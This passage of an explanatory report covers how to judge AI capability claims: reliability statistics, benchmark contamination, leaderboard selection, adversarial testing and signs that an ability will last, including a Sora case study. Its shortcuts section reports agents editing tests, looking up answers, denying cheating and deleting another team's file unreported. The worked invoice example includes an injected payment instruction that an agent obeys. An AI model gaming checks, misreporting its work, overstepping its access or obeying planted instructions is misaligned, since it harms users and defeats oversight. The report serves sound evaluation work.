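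Twenty successes without a failure therefore still allow a failure rate of about 15 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 successes, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. The approximation breaks down for very small numbers of trials, but under the exact formula, a single success is compatible with a system that fails 95 percent of the time.

The rule applies only if the trials resemble the intended use and the tester didn't stop as soon as the record looked good. Twenty runs of one refund request show only that the agent can probably handle that request. Twenty different requests would give better evidence of how it handles refunds in general.

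In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline-booking tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

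Over those two years of releases, reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness where it could. Most coped well with broken tools, but rewording the request made many of them do worse. The newer models' confidence matched their overall accuracy more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which users need to decide what to check.

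Part of the poor showing may come from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

*consistency = (2p − 1)²*

A model that fails all five runs gets a perfect score of 1 for consistency of outcome. If a later version succeeds in three of the five, its score drops to 0.04, although it has become more useful. This may help explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. But consistency of outcome is only one part of the overall reliability score, so this can't be the whole explanation. The study also covers just two benchmarks and none of the models released since the summer.

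Short tests can make an agent seem more reliable than it will be on long jobs. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success fell geometrically with the number of steps, as it would if each step had the same chance of going wrong. She projected a success rate of 42 percent at the length of GAIA tasks and 24 percent at a hundred steps, which corresponds to about 98.6 percent reliability on each step. *Beyond pass@1* drew on 23,392 runs and concluded that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became more complex. Anyone buying an agent for day-long work should test it on tasks of that length.

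### Use new tasks

A model's training data may contain the test questions or their answers. This is called contamination, and it can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. The obvious check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls.

In 2024, a team at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. In the final version of the team's paper, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models of the time barely dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old problems.

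That year, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with names and numbers that could be changed automatically. Most models did worse when the numbers changed. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percent when the researchers added a statement that didn't affect the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, they added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Memory alone doesn't explain this mistake, because a sound method would not have used the size of the fruit. New versions of a test can therefore reveal shallow methods as well as leaked answers.

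Contamination still occurs, although the models in both experiments are obsolete. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four downloadable Chinese base models, which are models that developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test and their answers, none of which were in its input. It also reproduced a typo, "examble".

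ERNIE reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80 percent of GSM8K, a math test, word for word. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and under 1 percent of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the method counts only word-for-word copies, so it misses anything a model learned from a leaked question but can't recite.

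The same researchers also tested two finished products, comparing each agent's score on 89 programming tasks with its score on modified versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The modified tasks may have been harder, so these drops don't measure contamination by themselves. A fair comparison would also need people, or a model older than the original test, to attempt both versions.

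Other evidence against Kimi is more direct. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but gives no limits for the voices. When researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden marking program checks. A well-read model might guess the usual ranges for a choir, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes an earlier study in which Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task to contradict one of these rules. The model kept following the old rule, which is hard to explain as guessing.

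Keeping a test private doesn't always keep its answers out of a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a secret medical test based on published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports were on the web, so a model could have learned the answers from them. Similarly, asking a model to predict a discovery tests its memory if its training data includes news of that discovery.

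Some benchmarks show no clear advantage on material that models could have seen in training. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests how well models understand online discussions. Six leading closed models scored about 49 percent on discussions from 2008 to 2018 and 51 percent on discussions from early 2026, which were too recent for them to have trained on. If the models had relied on memory, they should have done better on the old discussions. However, the two sets came from different websites, and the new discussions may have been easier. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover scientific findings, also showed no consistent advantage on findings published before a model's training data ended. But it has only 40 tasks, so its margins of error are wide enough to hide a fairly large effect.

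Contamination varies widely between models and between tests. Someone evaluating one product can avoid most of the problem by testing it on work from the past week.

### Check how a leaderboard chose its entries

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a request, sees two anonymous models' answers and picks the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into scores similar to Elo ratings in Go. Memorizing old questions should help less because users submit new ones every day, but a company can still gain from luck if it enters many models and publishes only the best score.

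In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the site, objected that this difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company exploits random error by entering many models. The margin on each copy's score was about 21 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 11 points. With errors of that size, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons, so the bias is small in practice,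 but it can move a model up several places in a crowded table.

More votes reduce the error. LMArena calculated that a company testing 50 models with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and said that even this would fade as new votes came in after release. It also criticised Singh and colleagues for arbitrarily choosing the spread of scores in a simulation that showed much larger gains. This criticism seems fair. Singh and colleagues also report the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 models in one place and about 50 points from 20 models in another.

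Some of the gain from private testing is real, since a company that picks the best of several different models may well release a better one. But that model may be better only at pleasing Arena's users. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues varied the share of Arena data used to train a model. Raising it from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of people, so the gain on the actual site could differ.

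Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, still lets companies test several private versions of a model. But Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. It also removes a model if the company releases a different version from the one it tested. Readers of the leaderboard should wait until a score is no longer preliminary and ignore small gaps between scores.

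### Look for shortcuts

A system can get a good score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. For example, an agent that has to make a faulty program pass its tests might edit the tests, so that they pass even though the program is still broken.

Agents can also look up the answers. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, built a tool to search its old test records for cheating. The tool found agents that had solved tasks with information they weren't supposed to have, and people checked every case it reported. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, cautions that the tool may have missed others. Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't seem to be enough. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports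 that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

The simplest check is to read the full record of what the agent did, including the files it opened and changed. This is slow, and both people and AI judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent took one, but this shows only whether the agent takes shortcuts of that kind.

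Gray Swan, a security company, published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 simulated settings and that each model attempts each version five times.

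| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts behavior other than score tampering. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent would have passed a test that measured only free space.

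The differences at the top of the table are less certain than they look. Twenty-five scenarios with five runs each would make 125 runs per model, so a rate of 0.8 percent means cheating in about one run. If the runs were independent, a model with a true rate of 2 percent would have a 28 percent chance of cheating no more than once in 125 runs. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, including some of the companies it ranks.

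A cheating rate also depends on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which were told that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents, 33 percent cheated when the shared record of other agents' work was empty, compared with 94 percent of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A company planning to use a team of agents therefore can't rely on a rate measured with one agent working alone.

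These rates don't show how much cheating raised a model's scores on other tests, because the scenarios are different. To find out, somebody has to check the successes on the original test and remove those that involved a shortcut. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks but took a shortcut on 15 of them, it has demonstrated the ability on 65. It might have been able to solve some of the other 15 without the shortcut, so its true ability could be higher.

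### Try to break it

Adversarial testing means searching for inputs that make the system fail. It can find serious weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, because ordinary tests sample the inputs that people expect.

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs specifically to beat it. These won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, though they did not play Go well. In the best-known attack, the opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save them. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts also learned it and could then beat these programs consistently without a computer's help.

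The weakness was hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing the trap, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. Go ought to be an easy case, since its rules never change and Go programs already train against opponents trying to win.

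Human experts have blind spots too, as people have pointed out. Chess masters fall into prepared traps and no one concludes that they can't play chess, which is a good reason not to say that KataGo "doesn't really play Go". But a person who loses several games to the same trick usually starts to look out for it, while a program with fixed parameters will keep falling for it until somebody retrains it. A program's blind spot also affects every copy of it, not just one player.

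A second reply is that failures on strange inputs need not matter in ordinary use. Whether that is right depends on how often such inputs occur. If *q* is the share of inputs that are strange in the relevant way, then

*overall failure rate = (1 − q) × failure rate on ordinary inputs + q × failure rate on strange inputs*

Suppose a system fails on 1 percent of ordinary inputs and 97 percent of strange ones. If one input in 10,000 is strange, its overall failure rate is 1.01 percent, and the weakness hardly matters. Someone who uses the Go program KataGo to study their own games can safely ignore the ring attack. But if a stranger profits from each failure, they will send strange inputs on purpose, and their share of all inputs could approach 100 percent. A spam filter, a fraud detector or an agent with access to a bank account has to work under those conditions.

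For most products, an adversarial test can start with rewording the request, adding irrelevant details, supplying documents that contradict each other, or hiding instructions in a file. Then somebody with a good reason to succeed, such as a paid security tester, tries to make the system fail. A failure found this way proves that the weakness exists but not that it is common. If the tester finds no failures, that may only mean the tester wasn't very good. In one large set of Gray Swan's public attack tests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI safeguards, and only 1,179 people succeeded.

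### A worked example

Suppose a company claims that its AI agent "processes supplier invoices with 95 percent accuracy", and a building firm that receives 1,000 invoices a month is thinking of buying it. All the figures here are invented.

The firm's accountant asks what the 95 percent means. The company says that it used 200 invoices from a public collection, gave the agent three tries at each, and counted an invoice as correct if any of the tries was. This is pass@3. If every invoice were equally hard and the tries were independent, the chance of success on one try would follow from

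*1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.95*

which gives a *p* of 63 percent. If the agent instead always succeeded on some invoices and always failed on the rest, its success rate on one try would be 95 percent. The true rate on the company's test could therefore be anywhere between the two, and since the collection is public, the agent may have seen the answers.

The accountant tests the agent on 60 of the firm's own invoices from the previous month. She counts an entry as correct only if the supplier, amount and tax code are all right. On the first try, the agent gets 51 right, or 85 percent. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 74 and 92 percent, so the company's 95 percent is unlikely to hold for this firm.

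She then runs all 60 invoices four more times. The agent gets 42 right every time, 14 some of the time, and 4 never, and its average stays at 85 percent. If every invoice had been equally hard, it would have got about 27 right in all five runs (0.85⁵ is 44 percent). The failures are therefore concentrated on particular invoices, and she finds that these all come from new or occasional suppliers. The agent gets all 40 invoices from regular suppliers right every time, but by the rule of three, its failure rate on such invoices could still be as high as 7.5 percent. She divides 3 by 40, the number of invoices, and not by 200, the number of attempts, because running the same invoice again doesn't tell her about other invoices.

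Next she reads the agent's records. For regular suppliers, it often copied the amount from the firm's purchase order without opening the invoice. The two amounts had always matched, so this shortcut produced a perfect score. She then tests whether the agent catches overcharges, which is one of the main reasons to read invoices. She alters ten invoices so that the supplier charges more than the firm agreed to pay, and the agent misses seven of the overcharges.

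Finally, she takes ten more invoices and adds a line of small print telling the reader to send payment to a new bank account. The agent obeys once. Ten trials are too few for a good estimate, but if the true rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 20 such invoices has an 88 percent chance of getting paid at least once.

The firm clearly shouldn't let the agent pay invoices by itself, but it could still use it to prepare entries for an employee to check. Entering an invoice by hand costs the firm $4. The agent costs $0.40 an invoice and the check costs $1, and the employee has to redo the 15 percent that are wrong:

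*$0.40 + $1.00 + 0.15 × $4.00 = $2.00*

The agent would save the firm about $2,000 a month, even though the company's claim about it was wrong. The saving depends on the employee checking the amount and bank details against the invoice itself each time, which will be harder to keep up after a few hundred correct entries in a row.

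## How to judge whether a demonstrated ability will last

The building firm's tests show how well the agent handles invoices today, but not whether the firm will still be able to buy it in two years, or at what price. Those are questions about durability. A capability is durable if people still reproduce it, use it and have access to it months or years after it was first demonstrated. An ability can be robust without being durable, or durable without being robust.

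OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public. OpenAI retired it soon afterwards, and the ability has had little use since, although OpenAI later used the training algorithm on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. By contrast, the image generator alignDRAW produced blurry pictures with no commercial value in 2015, but making pictures from captions became an industry.

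Five signs suggest that an ability will last: it fits an existing trend, others reproduce it, it gets cheaper, people keep using it, and it stays available. On the day of a demonstration, an observer can usually check only whether the ability fits the trend.

### It lies on a trend

When an ability continues a steady trend, what drove the trend probably still applies, so the next system is likely to have the ability too. A result far above every trend may be a breakthrough, a mistake, or an expensive one-off.

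METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, is the best-known trend of this kind. To measure task length, METR has software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the result is √(1 × 4), or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get valid times this way for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

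Each model then attempts each task around eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time in minutes, *t*:

*ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)*

A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50 percent the left side is 0, and at 80 percent it is ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for *t* gives the two horizons that METR reports:

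*50% horizon = 2^(α/β)*

*80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)*

Suppose a model has an *α* of 4.2 and a *β* of 0.6. Its 50 percent horizon is 128 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon is about 26 minutes. On a task that takes a person eight hours, it would succeed about 24 percent of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and METR ignores how long the model takes. The tasks are mostly software jobs with written instructions and an answer that a program can mark, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything a person does in two hours.

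METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and measures how long the horizon takes to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found faster growth since 2023, with the horizon doubling about every 4.3 months (131 days), or growing about sevenfold a year.

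METR updated the trend in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where judgement mattered. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A well-measured trend therefore supports a demonstration of an AI agent repairing a program, but not a demonstration of one choosing a research direction, even if both use the same model.

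### How much weight the METR trend can bear

The horizons depend on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of some models.

| Model | 50% horizon on 170 tasks | 50% horizon on 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
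| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days because the old models' horizons fell and the new ones' rose, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. The two versions of the task set also share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Because the best models fail few of the tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less.

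Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. The usual curve wrongly assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises and look the same on METR's chart. Correcting this mainly changes the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why tasks longer than those in the current data should follow the same line.

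They also found that a model's attempts at a task were all successes or all failures in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts were independent, with the fitted success rate, the figure would be about 60 percent. A 50 percent horizon therefore largely reflects a mix of tasks of that length that the model can do and tasks it can't, so it doesn't imply that retrying will usually turn a failure into a success.

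METR's figures for how long tasks take people may also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about these times. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical engineers, by about as much as people differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent.

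An error that changes all task lengths by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. If the true horizons are 2.3 times as long as METR's estimates, a rise from two hours to eight is really one from 4.6 hours to 18.4, which is still two doublings. An error that affects only the harder tasks would change the doubling time. For example, METR might have given those tasks to its best engineers, whose times would make them look shorter than they are for most people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

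Uncertainty about the level of models' time horizons makes only a modest difference when judging whether an ability will last. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 4.3 months, it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

The 80 percent horizon would be more useful to most buyers, but it is less reliable. METR (2026) warned in January that it isn't a fully independent estimate, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80 percent horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at easy tasks.

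Work inside companies may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure those horizons directly. They are estimates based on the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

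Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15 percent of a company's tasks are impossible and a model completes 90 percent of the rest, its overall success rate is 76.5 percent, so it has no 80 percent horizon. Even so, a 33-fold gap is too large to ignore. It equals about five doublings, or nearly two years of growth at METR's rate. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than that.

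The trend is also a better guide to the next few months than to the next few years. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different curves to the data. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Still, a forecast that an existing ability will last depends much less on the trend than a forecast of superhuman AI does, because models could still do the tasks they can do today even if growth stopped tomorrow.

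### Others reproduce it

If only one company can produce a result, the result may depend on that company's money, data or luck, or on a mistake nobody outside has found. When a second group gets the same result with its own system, most of these explanations become less likely. Customers also have an alternative to the first company.

Epoch AI has measured how long reproduction takes. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the most capable open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months for the period since January 2023.

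Epoch AI used a lenient test for catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

The true lag is probably even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Severe contamination in some Chinese open-weight models also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI also can't include the stronger models that companies haven't released.

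So it is normal if nobody has matched a new ability after two months. If nobody has matched it after a year, there should be a reason, such as a very high cost, a secret ingredient, or an original claim that was wrong. The four months are an average for general capability, though, and a particular skill can take much less or much more time. Reproduction isn't always independent either, because a developer can train a model on the answers of the system it is trying to match, and may then copy that system's faults as well.

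### It gets cheaper

A company can pay for almost any demonstration once, even if it can't afford to keep offering the ability. If the price of a fixed level of performance keeps falling, developers are finding more efficient ways to reach it, and the ability is less likely to disappear when investors stop funding it.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5's score on the MMLU exam. It fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a 286-fold drop, or a halving about every three months. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, with a median of 50-fold.

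Prices can fall just as fast at the frontier. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at $11.64 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The price fell 387-fold partly because the first attempt was wasteful. OpenAI had used an extraordinary amount of computing to get the best score it could, and a demonstration made that way can become much cheaper.

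A low price may not last, however, because a company can sell below cost to win customers and raise the price later. A buyer's bill can also rise while the price per token falls, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. The cost of a completed task is therefore a better comparison than the price per token.

A buyer can also work out how large a price rise it could absorb. The building firm's agent costs $0.40 an invoice and saves the firm $2.00 after that cost. The price could rise sixfold, to $2.40, before the agent stopped saving the firm money. A firm that saved only a few cents an invoice would depend on the supplier keeping the price close to its current level.

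### People keep using it

Total sign-ups measure curiosity, and they can only go up. Suppose two apps each gain a million new users a month for a year, so both can advertise 12 million downloads. If the first app keeps 1 percent of its users from one month to the next and the second keeps 90 percent, the first ends the year with about 1 million active users, nearly all of them new, and the second with 7.2 million.

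Good evidence comes from following a group of people who joined at the same time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) does this with OpenAI's own records. The people who signed up in the first months sent somewhat fewer messages in total during 2023 and 2024, but their use then rose again and by mid-2025 was higher than ever. These totals cover the whole group, so they already account for people who left. OpenAI employees were among the authors, and the records don't show how much of the use was valuable, but two and a half years is long enough for novelty to wear off.

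Measuring how long people stay with one model can be misleading, because a model can lose nearly all its users while the ability it demonstrated becomes more popular. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that in some groups of early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, about 40 percent were still using the model after five months. That was unusually high. Most of the developers who left a model had presumably switched to another one and were still using AI to write code.

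Use is also a check on publicity. IBM's Watson was famous, but doctors at MD Anderson never used it to treat patients.

### It stays available

A system can work well, have loyal customers and still disappear because a court, a business partner or its owner decides so.

Udio, for example, stopped users from downloading songs from its generator immediately after settling Universal Music Group's lawsuit against it on 29 October 2025. After an outcry, it gave users 48 hours in early November to download the songs they had already made. Udio and Universal planned a licensed service for 2026 in which songs would stay on the platform. The generator still made songs that were just as good, but a film-maker could no longer use it to get a song for a soundtrack.

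Its rival Suno settled with Warner Music that November on easier terms, agreeing to replace its models with licensed ones and limit downloads to paying customers. The two products were similar and faced much the same legal problem, but their customers ended up with very different rights. Nobody could have predicted this by testing the songs.

Courts may impose stricter limits. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this counted as copying, and that copyright law's exception for text and data mining did not cover it. The ruling was open to appeal, and it concerned lyrics in a language model, not recordings in a music generator. But GEMA had also sued Suno in Munich, over generated songs that it said closely resembled well-known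 hits. If a court treats a model itself as an illegal copy, the developer may have to retrain or withdraw it, not just filter its output.

Courts in other countries may rule differently. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. An ability can therefore become illegal to sell in one country while staying available in another. Open weights give users some protection against losing the ability, but a business that kept using a banned model would be taking a legal risk.

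When a company closes a working product, the reason is often commercial rather than legal. The company may be losing money on it or need the computers for something else, as happened with OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

### Sora in February 2024

OpenAI first showed Sora on 15 February 2024. It could turn a written description into a video up to a minute long, while most generators at the time managed only a few seconds. OpenAI published dozens of clips, along with some failures, but gave access only to safety testers and a few artists and film-makers.

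Sora combined diffusion with a transformer, a design that Saining Xie and William Peebles, later one of Sora's leaders, had proposed for images in 2022. OpenAI showed the same scenes generated by a small version of Sora and by versions trained with 4 and 32 times as much computing, and the videos clearly improved. The trend rested on only three points and on examples OpenAI chose, but it suggested that anyone with enough computers could make further progress.

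The other signs were missing. Nobody had reproduced Sora, and OpenAI had described the method only in outline. The public couldn't use it yet, and it had no price. OpenAI had also said little about the videos it was trained on, which should have worried anyone following the lawsuits over training data. Its robustness was in doubt too. That spring, the makers of *Air Head*, a short film that OpenAI used to promote Sora, said they had generated roughly 300 times as much footage as they used.

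In February 2024, a careful observer could have concluded that the ability to generate video from text would probably last, because it used known methods that improved with more computing power. But the observer had no good basis for judging whether Sora would last as a product.

| Sign | February 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lies on a trend | Yes, on thin evidence | Video generators kept improving |
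| Others reproduce it | Not yet | Rivals had similar products by June 2024 |
| It gets cheaper | No price | $0.10 a second for developers by October 2025, but OpenAI was losing money |
| People keep using it | No public users | Many downloads, very low retention |
| It stays available | Not yet released | OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026; rival generators remained |

Other companies quickly reproduced Sora's ability. In June 2024 the Chinese company Kuaishou released Kling, and the American companies Luma and Runway released new video generators. OpenAI didn't open Sora to paying customers until December, so the public could use these competing models six months before they could use Sora. By early 2025, Tencent and Alibaba had released capable video models with open weights.

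In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora 2, with an app in which people could share their videos. More than a million people downloaded the app in under five days, faster than ChatGPT reached a million users. But a month later Peebles admitted that the economics were "completely unsustainable". Olivia Moore, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, published outside estimates that about 1 percent of the app's users were still using it after 30 days, compared with about 32 percent for TikTok. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that new installations also fell, by 45 percent in January 2026.

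In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Sora looked stronger than ever by the usual signs of commercial success, but on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the Disney deal collapsed. The app and website would run until 26 April, and developers would have access until 24 September. OpenAI said its researchers would keep working on simulated worlds to help train robots.

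The verdict from February 2024 was right about the technology, since people could still make videos from descriptions with several other generators after Sora closed. It would have been easy to misjudge the product, because the most visible evidence, a million downloads and a famous partner, suggested that it would last. Retention and cost were better guides, but neither was known until twenty months after the first demonstration.

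### How far to trust a sign on launch day

Sora is one case, and this report applied the five signs to it after its outcome was known. Nobody has tested the signs on a long list of old demonstrations to see how often they are right, so any numbers attached to them are guesses. An example with invented figures can still show how the signs might combine.

Suppose half of all impressive demonstrations last, and 80 percent of the lasting ones lie on a trend at launch, compared with 40 percent of the others. Finding a trend then doubles the odds of lasting from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises the probability from 50 to 67 percent. If 90 percent of lasting demonstrations and 30 percent of the others are reproduced within six months, a reproduction in that time triples the odds to 6:1, or 86 percent. This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, but they often aren't. Cheaper computing can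 both extend a trend and make reproduction easier, so the real gain is probably smaller.

Missing signs shouldn't count against an ability on launch day. Every new system lacks long-term users, including those that later have hundreds of millions. A missing sign starts to count against the ability only after it has had time to appear, which takes a month or two after public release for retention, six months to a year after the demonstration for reproduction, and about a year for prices. Availability never becomes certain. For example, Udio's users lost the ability to download their songs after eighteen months of normal service.

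Someone who has to decide sooner can limit the damage from being wrong. Developers who used Sora had six months' notice, which was enough time to switch to another generator if their software could work with one. App users had about a month to save their videos.
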